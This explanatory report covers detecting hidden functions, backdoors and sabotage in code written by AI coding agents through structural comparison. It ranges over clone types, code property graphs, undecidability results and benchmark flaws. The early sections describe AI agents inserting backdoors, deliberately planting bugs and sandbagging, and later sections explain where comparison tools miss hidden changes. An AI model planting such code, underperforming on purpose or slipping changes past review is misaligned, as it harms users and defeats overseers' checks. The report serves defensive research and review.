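# Finding hidden functions and sabotage in AI-written code by comparing program structure

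## Hidden functions in code and the ways programs are compared

Structural comparison scores how similar two programs are in form, without running them. Teachers use it to catch copied homework, and security analysts use it to recognise new variants of old malware. A newer question is whether it can reveal that an AI system has hidden an unrequested function in the code it writes for people, or has deliberately done the work badly.

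The question has become practical because coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code with little supervision, now write much of the code. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI developer Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that entered the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic is an extreme case. Developers at more than 500 organisations said AI wrote about 30% of their code in the first quarter of 2026, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*. Those answers are guesses, and DX sells tools for measuring developers' work. DX's report on the second quarter is titled *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, which suggests the share has risen.

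People read only part of this output. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that AI agents had opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%. Some review probably happens where GitHub does not record it. In repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, the human-written ones went unreviewed slightly more often (34.5% against 28.9%), and a person took part in reviewing about three in ten of each kind. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' requests without review fell steadily over the months it covered. Among projects that skip some reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, so these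 projects seem to choose what to review by risk.

But the reviewer is often another machine. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey, sponsored by a vendor of AI review software, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 47% said their organisations let agents review code that the same agents had written, and only 26% felt very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdrew an earlier recommendation to review every generated line, but maintained that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it.

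### Hidden, harmful and deliberate

MITRE's *CWE-912*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines hidden functionality as functionality that is undocumented, absent from the specification, and not accessible through an interface obvious to users or administrators. The functionality need not be malicious. The category includes "Easter eggs", such as games that programmers hide as jokes, and hard-coded accounts that make maintenance easier. A narrower entry beneath it, CWE-506, covers embedded malicious code. MITRE's example is a payment function that authorises a credit card and, in one extra line, emails the card number to the developer.

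A backdoor is hidden functionality that someone added on purpose and that acts only under conditions its author knows. The card-stealing line is malicious but not a backdoor in this sense, because it acts on every card. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) divide a backdoor into four parts: an input source, a trigger that tests the input, a payload that runs when the test succeeds, and the privileged state the payload leads to. A simple example is a login routine that also accepts one fixed password.

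Thomas and Francillon also distinguish a backdoor from a bug by comparing three descriptions of one system: what the developer had in mind, what the program actually does, and what the user expects. A backdoor is present in the first two but not the third, while an accidental vulnerability is present only in the second. The two therefore differ only in the developer's intention, which is not in the code. Sometimes the intention is still clear from the code, because nobody writes a check for a secret password by accident, and all eleven real backdoors that Thomas and Francillon tabulated had explicit triggers of this kind. But they conclude that when the trigger is a programming error, a planted flaw is technically indistinguishable from an accidental one.

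Whether a function counts as hidden can depend on facts outside the program, as a dispute over a hospital device shows. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that the firmware of a patient monitor contained a backdoor with a hard-coded internet address, and filed it under CWE-912 (CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*). The security company Claroty examined the same device and disagreed. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* points out that the operator manual prints the address and tells hospitals to assign it to their own central server, which makes the design dangerous but hardly hidden. Both sides found the address in the firmware but disagreed about the manual and what it implied about intent, which no comparison of program structure would have settled.

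AI agents raise concerns beyond backdoors. Sabotage here means deliberate harm to the work an agent was asked to do. Researchers at Anthropic give two examples from their own field: a model that deliberately inserts bugs into research code, and one that designs flawed experiments. Anthropic's formal definition covers only autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, lists the routes to catastrophe that the report considers, including code backdoors that would help future misaligned models and "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research.

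Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability while appearing to try. Even a large drop in performance can look like ordinary mediocrity. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers trained a test model to underperform at writing code, and it scored 14 percentage points below its real ability on a standard benchmark. Sandbagging is hard to detect by comparing program structure because, unlike a backdoor, a slow algorithm or a missed edge case may add nothing to the program. Many honest programmers also write slow algorithms and miss edge cases.

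### One function in several forms

Testing is the usual way to learn what a program does, but tests cover only the conditions the tester thought of, so they miss a backdoor triggered by any other condition. MITRE's entry recommends measuring which code the tests reach and closely reading the rest. Structural methods avoid this problem by analyzing the program without running it. What they can detect depends on how they represent the program.

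The harmless function below has the same structure as the example in *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs* (Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues, 2014). It reads a temperature and, if the value is under a limit, doubles it and displays the result.

```
void record() {
    int t = read_sensor();   // current value
    if (t < LIMIT) {
        int d = 2 * t;
        show(d);
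    }
}
```

As text, the function keeps everything, including the comment and the indentation, so two programmers with different habits produce different text for the same logic. The next form is a sequence of tokens, the smallest meaningful units of the language. The third line becomes seven of them:

```
if   (   t   <   LIMIT   )   {
```

Spacing and comments have gone. Many tools also replace every name with a placeholder, so that renaming a variable makes no difference. What a flat sequence lacks is any explicit record of which piece sits inside which, and a syntax tree supplies that:

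```
function record
├── declare t
│   └── call read_sensor
└── if
    ├── t < LIMIT
    └── block
        ├── declare d
        │   └── 2 * t
        └── call show
            └── d
```

The tree drops accidents of notation. In the language C, for instance, one declaration of two variables and two declarations of one variable each usually give the same tree. It does not spell out the order in which statements run or where a value goes after its creation. For the order, analysts draw a control-flow graph, a diagram of a function's blocks of instructions and the jumps between them. Here each statement has its own block:

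```
entry → t = read_sensor() → t < LIMIT ?
                              ├─ true  → d = 2 * t → show(d) → exit
                              └─ false → exit
```

Now both possible paths are visible, but the graph has no link to record that the number on display came from the sensor. Yamaguchi and colleagues take that information from a third structure, the program dependence graph, which links each statement to the ones whose values or conditions it relies on and in turn loses the order of execution. Their contribution was to join all three. Every statement and every condition has a node in each structure, so the structures can share those nodes and differ only in their links. The result is a code property graph:

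```
syntax links     as in the tree
control links    as in the control-flow graph
data links       t = read_sensor() → t < LIMIT     (through t)
                 t = read_sensor() → d = 2 * t     (through t)
                 d = 2 * t         → show(d)       (through d)
condition links  t < LIMIT → d = 2 * t     (if true)
                 t < LIMIT → show(d)       (if true)
```

*Code Property Graph*, the documentation for the current analysis tool Joern, still describes essentially this graph. The graph's links are directed and labelled, two nodes can have several links between them, and every node has a type.

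MITRE's card-stealing line shows why the choice of representation matters. In the syntax tree, it is one function call among many. In a control-flow graph, it adds a step to an existing path but no new branch, so the overall shape hardly changes. The code property graph shows the suspicious part, which is a new data link from the card number to a function that sends mail. A fixed password in a login routine does change the shape of the control-flow graph, because it adds a condition and a path.

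Compiled programs have lost their comments and usually most of their names, so binary similarity, the comparison of compiled code, generally compares individual functions using their machine instructions and the control-flow graphs recovered from them. Many recent tools for both source and compiled code convert one or more of these forms into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of code, so that similar code gets similar numbers.

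### Four types of clone

A code clone is a piece of source code that matches another, and researchers sort clones into four types. The definitions here follow *SemanticCloneBench*, by Al-omari, Roy and Chen, and each example is a variant of `d = 2 * t; show(d);`.

- **Type 1** differs only in spacing, layout and comments: `d=2*t; show(d); // double it`
- **Type 2** may also differ in names, types and fixed values: `size = 3 * n; show(size);`
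- **Type 3** also has statements added, changed or removed: `d = 2 * t; save(d); show(d);`
- **Type 4**, the semantic clone, performs the same computation through different syntax: `show(t + t);`

Real semantic clones can look quite different from each other. Al-omari and colleagues show two functions from a programming question-and-answer site that both convert a string of digits to a number. One copies the string into an array, counts down through the powers of ten and calls a library routine to read each digit. The other works on the string directly, gets each digit by subtracting the character code for zero, and skips the zeros.

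The first three clone types are defined by similar text, and Al-omari and colleagues note that two fragments can qualify even when they do different things. A clean function and a copy with one malicious statement are Type 3 clones and score as similar on almost any measure of form, so a high similarity score is weak evidence of safety. A low score is also weak evidence of harm, because a clean function and an honest rewrite by another programmer are Type 4 clones and may differ greatly in form.

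### Resemblance to the bad, departure from the good

Analysts can use a similarity score in two different ways. One is to look for code that resembles something they already know to be bad. Researchers used control-flow graphs early on to detect variants of known malicious programs. Yamaguchi and colleagues did something similar for vulnerabilities. They wrote templates for common types, searched the code property graph of the Linux kernel for matches, and found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

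The other approach is to compare the suspect program with a reference and look for differences. The reference might be the previous version of the software, a second program written for the same task, or a profile of what programs of that kind normally contain. Thomas and Francillon's framework fits this approach because it defines a backdoor as a part of the actual system that is missing from the system the user expects. They also suggest comparing successive versions of a closed-source program to find where a suspicious construct first appeared, and then asking whether the change had a legitimate reason.

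For code from an AI agent, the second use, measuring departure from a reference, matters more. An agent that writes a backdoor for one particular codebase produces a new program, so no collection of known specimens contains a match. Templates help a little because they describe a type of flaw, such as a fixed password, and can catch new instances of it, but someone has to have thought of the pattern first. Comparing against a reference does not require anyone to anticipate the flaw. However, every useful change also departs from the old version, and a program written from scratch has no old version. No procedure can decide for all pairs of programs whether they behave alike, so the score is only a proxy for behaviour.

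Knowing whether an AI wrote a piece of code would not show whether anything is hidden in it.

### Measures of accuracy

Studies of these methods report a few numbers, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 changes to a codebase, 10 of which contain a hidden function.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a hidden function | 8 | 2 | 10 |
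| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |

Recall is the share of bad items that the detector finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. In clone research, recall means the share of true matching pairs that a tool reports. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%. Even at that rate, 99 of the 107 alarms are false because hidden functions are rare in this example.

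Both figures depend on where the operator sets the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more of the bad changes but also flags more of the harmless ones. AUC measures how well the scores rank the changes, without needing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad change scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example contains 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of one bad and one harmless change, and if the bad change scores higher in 8,910 of them, the AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

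Recall@1 measures how often a search tool ranks the right match first. The tool takes one function and ranks a pool of candidates by their similarity to it. If the right match comes first for 62 of 100 functions, recall@1 is 0.62. The score depends heavily on the size of the pool, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong function to rank first. A score from a pool of a hundred is therefore a poor predictor of the score from a pool of a million.

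## What a comparison of structure can show in principle

Mathematicians had worked out by the early 1950s that no tool can take any two programs and report whether they always behave alike. With such a tool, a reviewer could compare an agent's rewrite with the original and catch every hidden function.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no general method can decide whether a program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem covers properties such as "always returns the correct shipping fee" and "behaves exactly like this other program". It doesn't cover "contains a loop", which concerns how the program is written and which a computer can check by reading the text.

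The reason comes from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* gives a short version of Alan Turing's proof that no program can answer it in every case. Suppose a program called HALTS could. Someone could then write a second program that runs HALTS on itself and does the opposite of the result, looping forever if the answer is "finishes" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so HALTS cannot exist.

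A perfect equivalence checker would bring HALTS back. Let `fee` be an ordinary function that returns a shipping fee, and let A be any program at all. Now put A in front of it:

```
int fee2(int zone, int kg) {
    run(A);                  // ignore whatever A produces
    return fee(zone, kg);
}
```

`fee2` returns the same fees as `fee` if A finishes, and never returns anything if A runs forever. A checker that could determine whether the two functions return the same fees would therefore also determine whether A finishes, and no program can do that for every A.

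Banning programs that might run forever does not solve the problem, because there are still infinitely many inputs to check. Rice showed that the result still holds for primitive recursive functions, which programs that always finish can compute.

A backdoor may leave a program's output unchanged and do its harm through an action, such as sending an email. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) restates Rice's theorem for the sequence of actions a program performs. It finds that a procedure that kept trying more programs on more inputs for longer would eventually list every harmful program, because one harmful run is enough to identify it, but no procedure can list all the safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches a similar one-sided result for gatekeepers of AI agents.

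### Cohen's result on viruses

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, applied this kind of reasoning to malicious code. A detector that judges from a program's appearance whether it is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs, will be wrong about a program that runs the detector on itself and infects others only if the result is "not a virus". Cohen made the same argument about comparison. Two variants of one program can run an equivalence checker on themselves, then behave differently if the result is "equivalent" and identically if it is "not equivalent", so either result is wrong.

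*Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, describes a small gap in the virus argument, which does not rule out a detector that is itself a virus. Cohen later published a more formal proof based on the halting problem. David Chess and Steve White then showed that, in theory, some viruses defeat every detector that raises no false alarms, even when the analyst has a sample of the virus and understands it completely.

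The programs in these proofs are contrived, and a proof of impossibility needs only one case where a method fails. Cohen also pointed out that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, even though no single scheme detects them all.

### Approximation, small languages and single proofs

A detector has to be wrong on some inputs or give no answer, but Evans notes that it can still be right nearly all the time. Its makers can choose between more false alarms and more misses. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool that matched programs against templates of malicious behaviour. Because this task is undecidable in general, the tool answered only "yes" or "don't know". It recognised all 14 variants of two email worms but missed a third worm because of a limitation in the prototype.

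Real computers also have finite memory, so in theory one could run a program until it either stopped or repeated an earlier state. This is impractical because even Evans's example of a very simple computer, with 16 kilobytes of memory, can be in 2^131,072 different states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

Exact answers do become practical if the language is restricted enough. Zhang, Kappé and colleagues (2024), in *CF-GKAT*, describe a range of ways to call two programs equal. The strictest is identical syntax, which is easy to check but treats these two lines as different:

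```
if t then p else q
if not t then q else p
```

The strongest form of equivalence between two programs is identical output on every input, which is undecidable. A weaker form treats most tests and actions as symbols without meaning, and requires only that both programs always perform the same actions in the same order. With a fixed set of tests, a computer can check this in nearly linear time. *Outrunning Big KATs* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster way to check this form of equivalence, with no false positives or false negatives, and its experiments exposed a bug in Ghidra, a widely used tool for turning compiled programs back into readable code. But the method treats `show(2 * t)` and `show(t + t)` as unrelated actions, so many harmless rewrites fail the check.

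The theorems also allow proofs about particular programs, and AI systems have become good at writing them. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, gave coding agents 189 small functions and asked for faster versions, each with a machine-checked proof that it always returns the same result as the original. The agents succeeded on 156. One original function looked for the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying exponentially many combinations. The agent's version used a table instead and ran more than 4,000 times faster. The two versions have little structure in common, but the proof shows that they agree on every input. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a larger proof, about 6,000 lines written by a language model, that a compiler preserves the meaning of programs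 that terminate.

Structural comparison is still needed because not every change comes with such a proof. Ye and colleagues left out functions that perform input and output or call foreign code, where many backdoors would act. A failed proof attempt is also ambiguous, because the rewrite may be wrong or the agent may not have found the proof. Equivalence is the wrong requirement when someone has asked for a new feature, since the new program is supposed to behave differently. And a program proven equivalent to the original would keep any backdoor the original had.

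A language model's opinion on whether two programs are equivalent is much weaker evidence than a proof. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, tested five models on 200 pairs of equivalent programs. Every model gave the right verdict at least 66% of the time, but without feedback they produced valid proofs on only 36% to 94% of tasks, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues warn that a correct verdict may rest on superficial similarity. *EquiBench* (2025), which tested older models, found a related bias in which models tended to call heavily transformed programs inequivalent even when they were equivalent.

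### A shipping-fee example

The models' mistake is easy to make, because programs that look alike can behave differently and programs that look different can behave the same. This function charges 2 per kilogram, plus 5 for parcels to zone 1 and 12 for parcels anywhere else:

```
int fee(int zone, int kg) {
    int base, load = 2 * kg;
    switch (zone) {
        case 1:  base = 5;  break;
        default: base = 12; break;
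    }
    return base + load;
}
```

Its control-flow graph has five nodes, if each statement or condition that does something at run time gets its own, and five links:

```
load = 2 * kg → zone ?
                  ├─ 1     → base = 5  → return base + load
                  └─ other → base = 12 → return base + load
```

(The last node appears twice on the page but only once in the graph.) That makes 10 elements. A simple similarity score divides the number of elements two graphs share by the number of distinct elements across both.

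Now suppose someone adds one line that nobody asked for, `case 9: return 0;`, so that parcels to zone 9 travel free. The graph gains one node and one link and keeps everything else. An honest programmer, meanwhile, rewrites the original without changing any fee:

```
int fee(int zone, int kg) {
    int load = 2 * kg;
    int base = 12;
    if (zone == 1)
        base = 5;
    return base + load;
}
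```

This version also has five nodes and five links. Four of the nodes match the original, but the fifth is a new condition, `zone == 1`, and the statements come in a different order. Only the link from `base = 5` to the return statement remains.

| Version | Elements | Shared with original | Different elements in both | Similarity | Same fees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added branch | 12 | 10 | 12 | 0.83 | No |
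| Honest rewrite | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0.33 | Yes |

The honest rewrite looks far more suspicious than the version with the added branch. If a tool flags every version below some similarity threshold, any threshold high enough to catch the added branch will also catch the rewrite. The problem is worse in larger programs. In a program of 1,000 elements, the same two-element addition would leave a similarity of 0.998.

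A tool can instead match the two graphs and list the nodes and links that have no counterpart. For the added branch, the list contains only `return 0` and the link to it from zone 9, so a reviewer can see at once what is new and ask who wanted it. For the rewrite, the list is longer, with five elements gone and five new ones, but the only new node is a test of the zone, which the original also tested. A single score for the whole program omits these details. Even graph matching networks, which are neural networks that look for corresponding nodes in two graphs, normally reduce the result to a single score.

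The list of unmatched parts needs to cover both programs, because an agent can sabotage a program by deleting a safety check. The new version then contains nothing extra, and the missing check shows up only among the unmatched parts of the old one. An unmatched part is not necessarily harmful, since the graph would be the same if the shop had wanted free shipping to zone 9.

Both methods also miss any difference that the representation leaves out. Many tools replace fixed values with placeholders so that trivial edits don't affect the comparison. If someone changes `base = 12` to `base = 1`, such a tool still reports a similarity of 1.0, although most customers now pay 11 less. If the function read its rates from a settings file, someone could change every fee without changing the graph. The methods miss these changes even when nobody is trying to hide them, and researchers have measured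 how much further deliberate disguise reduces accuracy.

### Presence and intent

A tool that finds the zone 9 branch has shown that the branch exists, but the branch could be fraud or a promotion that someone forgot to document.

Thomas and Francillon define a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by giving access to otherwise privileged functions or information. Hidden code that grants free shipping would not qualify. They model the system as a state machine, a set of states with transitions between them. To detect a backdoor, an analyst has to recover from the real program a state machine that contains the trigger, the payload and a path from the trigger to the payload. A good enough analysis of the program's structure can do this, but the analyst must also show that the developer intended the construct to be there.

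How hard that is depends on the trigger. Thomas and Francillon call a construct with an explicit trigger, such as a fixed password, an intentional backdoor. If the trigger looks like a bug, they call the construct a deniable backdoor when there is a non-technical case that someone planted it, and an accidental vulnerability when there is no evidence of intent.

Some evidence of intent can come from the program itself. A fragment that only raises a user's privileges and that normal execution never reaches is hard to explain innocently. Thomas and Francillon discuss a demonstration backdoor that two researchers built into the web server Nginx. Its payload arguably looks deliberate once someone finds it, but they still class the backdoor as deniable because its trigger looks like a bug. Other evidence comes from a project's history. Version logs can show who added a line and when, as they did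 after a failed attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel in 2003. Thomas and Francillon concede that all these methods rely on human intuition and do not prove intent.

Manufacturers make use of this uncertainty. Thomas (2018), in *Backdoor Detection Systems for Embedded Devices*, writes that many of them dismiss reported backdoors as accidents or leftover debugging functions. Sometimes the company selling the device did not write the backdoor. One backdoor reached routers sold by Cisco, Netgear and Linksys through shared code from another manufacturer, SerComm. Comparing the routers' software could reveal the shared code, but not which of the companies knew what it did.

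## How accurately source-code comparison finds matching programs

Most published evidence on comparing source code comes from clone detection, in which a tool classifies two pieces of code as matching or not. The main methods look for shared runs of text, matching syntax trees, or similar embeddings.

### Fingerprints from runs of tokens

Comparing every passage of every program with every other would be slow, so many tools reduce each program to a small set of numbers, called fingerprints, and look for numbers in common. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a way to choose the fingerprints so that no long shared passage is missed.

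The tool first strips out whatever should not count, such as spacing and variable names. It then takes every run of *k* consecutive symbols and converts each run to a number with a hash function, which gives equal runs equal numbers and rarely gives different runs the same one. Schleimer and colleagues hash runs of characters, but the method works the same way on tokens. Here is a line from the earlier temperature function, `int d = 2 * t; show(d);`, with V for each variable, runs of three tokens, and invented hashes:

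```
tokens   int V = 2 * V ; show ( V ) ;
hashes   61 35 78 22 90 47 13 84 56 39
```

The hash of `int V =` is 61, the hash of `V = 2` is 35, and so on. Next, the tool slides a window of *w* hashes along the list and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. With *w* = 4, the first window holds 61, 35, 78 and 22, so the tool keeps 22. Across all seven windows, it keeps only 22 and 13.

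Now suppose someone inserts `save(d);` before the last statement:

```
tokens   int V = 2 * V ; save ( V ) ; show ( V ) ;
hashes   61 35 78 22 90 71 18 66 56 39 95 13 84 56 39
kept     22 18 39 13
```

Both of the original's fingerprints remain in the new code, so the tool finds the old code inside it. The tool will find any shared run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 symbols, here six tokens, because such a run produces *w* identical hashes in a row. These fill a window in both programs, and the tool picks the same fingerprint from each. Runs shorter than *k* never match, which keeps common idioms from counting as copying. If the hashes behave like random numbers, the tool keeps about 2/(*w* + 1) of them, and Schleimer and colleagues proved that no method that chooses from each window by its contents alone can keep a smaller fraction than 1.5/(*w* + 1).

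The plagiarism service MOSS uses document fingerprints to check programming assignments. Schleimer and colleagues report that it had no apparent false positives, and they traced each of the few reported misses to a bug or a user's error. However, these results are for finding copied text. Winnowing may well miss the match between the original and `show(t + t);`, which does the same job but shares no run of six tokens with it.

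Schleimer and colleagues also required that adding material to a document should not disturb the matches in the old part. This suits a teacher, but a reviewer looking for an added backdoor needs the fingerprints that appear only in the new version, here 18 and 39. Of these, 39 is noise. It stands for `V ) ;`, which is also in the original, but the tool did not keep that fingerprint from the original.

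### Matching syntax trees

A tree-matching tool parses both programs into syntax trees, usually replaces names with placeholders, and looks for branches of one tree that also occur in the other. A large codebase has too many branches to compare one by one, so the tool can first sort them by a summary that is quick to compute, such as how many nodes of each type they contain, and compare only branches with similar summaries. It then scores each candidate pair, for example by dividing twice the number of shared nodes by the total number of nodes in both branches.

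In the tree drawn earlier, the block that doubles and displays the temperature has five nodes. Adding `save(d);` makes seven, so the score is 2 × 5 / 12, or 0.83. The rewrite `show(t + t);` has three nodes, and only the block and the call match, so its score is 0.5. *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) says that Deckard, a well-known tool of this type, uses only structure and ignores the words in the code. It adds that such traditional tools have had limited success with semantic clones, such as a bubble sort and a quick sort.

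### Learned embeddings and a threshold

Neural networks can learn from examples which differences between programs to ignore. The network converts each program to an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the detector reports a match if the two embeddings are similar enough. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of the two embeddings by the product of their vector lengths. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold of 0.5, so this pair would count as a match.

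The network can take either plain text or the syntax tree as input. ASTNN, a frequent baseline in this research, splits the tree into statement-sized pieces, encodes each one, and passes the encodings in sequence to a second network that produces the embedding.

One training method, contrastive learning, pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. In the version that Kitsios and colleagues used, each pair of programs adds a penalty that depends on the distance *D* between the two embeddings and a fixed margin *m*:

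```
labelled as matching:       penalty = D²
labelled as not matching:   penalty = max(0, m − D)²
```

With a margin of 0.5, a non-matching pair at distance 0.2 has a penalty of 0.09, and one at distance 0.6 has none. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty, so the labels alone determine what it learns to treat as the same.

Clone researchers mostly report F1, which combines recall (*R*) with precision (*P*), the share of reported matches that are real. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). In the earlier invented example of 1,000 code changes, recall was 80% but precision was 8/107, or 7%, which gives an F1 of 0.14. A useless detector can still have a misleadingly high F1. If half the pairs in a test match, a detector that reports every pair as a match has an F1 of 0.67.

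### BigCloneBench

Training a detector takes many labelled pairs, and the most common source has been BigCloneBench, a collection of Java methods that Svajlenko and colleagues released in 2014. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) describes how it was built. Svajlenko and colleagues chose 43 common tasks, such as copying a file, and wrote short example functions for each. A keyword search through the code of 25,000 open-source projects then produced about 78,000 candidate methods. Judges assessed individually whether each method performed the task, and 88% of the methods had only one judge.

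The benchmark's makers paired every accepted function for a task with every other and counted each pair as a clone, without anyone judging the pairs themselves. For file copying, 3,090 functions produced 4.8 million pairs, more than half of the 8.9 million in the benchmark.

The instructions allowed a method to "exceed the specification by performing additional related or unrelated tasks" and still pass. One method accepted for file copying is 762 lines long, and copying a file is a small part of what it does. Another prints a configuration file to the screen. The benchmark treats both as clones of a three-line function that copies a file.

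The makers built the benchmark to measure the recall of tools that look for similar text, and Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul consider it still valid for that purpose. The problem is with the pairs that share less than half their text, which make up 95% of the total and which other researchers began to use as a source of semantic clones.

To check how many of these pairs were semantic clones, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul drew a random sample of 406 covering all 43 tasks. Each researcher independently checked whether the two methods in a pair had the same main function, and they then discussed the 42 pairs on which they disagreed. They concluded that 379 pairs, or 93%, did not have the same main function. Classifications by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, matched theirs on 97% of the pairs. The researchers applied a stricter rule than the original judges had, so the 93% shows how poorly the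 labels fit the usual definition of a semantic clone, not that the judges were careless.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also reviewed 179 papers that used the benchmark. They had criticised the dataset before, so to limit their own bias they had a language model extract how each paper used the data, and Krinke checked the results by hand. Of the 179 papers, 139 used these pairs to evaluate semantic clone detection, and all 139 reported recall or F1 above 80%. Because most of the labels are wrong, a detector could not score that well by recognising equivalent programs. The researchers conclude that the detectors probably learned quirks of the dataset.

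Yu and colleagues had already identified one such quirk, the choice of names. They built a deliberately crude detector with a single linear layer. It received only the set of words and node types in each syntax tree, such as `FileInputStream` or "for statement", without their order or connections. On BigCloneBench it reached an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.93 to 0.96 for three deep networks. On OJClone, a set of student solutions to programming problems, it scored only 0.70, while the two deep networks that could process C scored 0.98 and 0.99.

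The names in BigCloneBench programs revealed which ones matched because the keyword search had selected for those names. Yu and colleagues listed the 20 most frequent names for each task and found almost no overlap between tasks (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.47 in OJClone). They then replaced the type, variable and method names in the test programs with neutral ones. F1 fell by between 0.16 and 0.28 for the deep networks trained on the original names. Networks trained on neutral names kept nearly all of their accuracy, so they can learn from other features if the names are uninformative. But Yu and colleagues accepted the benchmark's labels, so even these better scores are weak evidence that the networks can detect semantic clones.

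### Tasks absent from training

A detector for real projects has to handle functions unlike any in its training data. The usual test does not measure this, because it splits pairs at random, which puts examples of the same task in both the training and test sets. Kitsios and colleagues re-tested three detectors using splits that put each task in only one set. CodeBERT reads code as text, ASTNN uses syntax trees, and CodeGrid treats the layout of the code as an image.

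They first made a balanced version of BigCloneBench with 200 pairs for each of 23 tasks. In one test, they trained the detectors on 22 tasks and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this until each task had been left out once. In another, they trained the detectors on BigCloneBench and tested them on SemanticCloneBench, the question-and-answer pairs that Al-omari and colleagues had collected. The table gives F1, with the share of correct answers in brackets for the last two columns.

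| Detector | Same tasks in training and test | One task held out | New dataset | New dataset, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.66 (50%) | 0.84 (85%) |
| ASTNN | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.65 (49%) | 0.71 (62%) |
| CodeGrid | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.64 (51%) | 0.64 (51%) |

Half the pairs in the new dataset matched, so an F1 of 0.65 means the three detectors did no better than chance. Rebalancing the data did not cause the drop, since all three still scored above 0.92 on the balanced set when it was split randomly. Contrastive training restored CodeBERT's performance but barely helped CodeGrid. Kitsios and colleagues repeated the experiments with OJClone in place of BigCloneBench because OJClone's labels are stricter, and the detectors again transferred poorly.

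### Language models as detectors

General language models need no special training to compare two programs. A user can paste them in and ask whether they match. Kitsios and colleagues tried three models, with one matching and one non-matching pair in the prompt as examples. When the examples came from a different programming task, F1 on BigCloneBench fell by only 3 points on average, to between 0.59 and 0.68. However, the models may have seen code for all these tasks during their original training, so the tasks may not have been new to them. On OJClone the same models scored 0.95 to 0.99.

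In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap between datasets. They tested five models, now well behind the best, with four prompts. Their main test had 700 matching and 700 non-matching pairs of Java programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming contests. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with an F1 of 0.94 and no false alarms on one of the prompts. With the same prompt, its F1 was 0.72 lower on BigCloneBench pairs with the same spread of textual similarity.

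Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy on contest programs does not carry over to open-source software. A simpler explanation is that the BigCloneBench labels don't fit the question in the prompt. The prompt asked whether the two programs solve identical problems with the same inputs and outputs, and for most of the dissimilar BigCloneBench pairs the right answer is no, even though the benchmark labels them as matches. Consistent with this, o3-mini, the best model on CodeNet, lost the most on BigCloneBench, while Llama 3.1, the weakest on CodeNet, lost the least.

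The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Mistral, a small open model, scored 0.47 with one prompt and 0.93 with another. To measure consistency, Zhu and colleagues submitted every pair five times and counted how many answers always matched the first. More than 90% did for o3-mini, and in nearly all cases for GPT-4o and its smaller version. For Llama 3.1, at least 40% of answers had changed by the fifth attempt, and with one prompt about 80% had. F1 changed by at most 0.03 in all these cases, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A stable F1 is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer can rely on a model's answer about one particular program.

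### Clones in AI-written code

In *Exploring the Boundaries Between LLM Code Clone Detection and Code Similarity Assessment*, Zhang and Saber (2025) found that Meta's LLaMA 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both detected a much larger share of the semantic clones in AI-written code than in human code. The human code came from BigCloneBench. The AI code came from GPTCloneBench, whose makers had asked GPT-3 to rewrite human code fragments. Zhang and Saber suggest that the models may be biased towards AI-written code.

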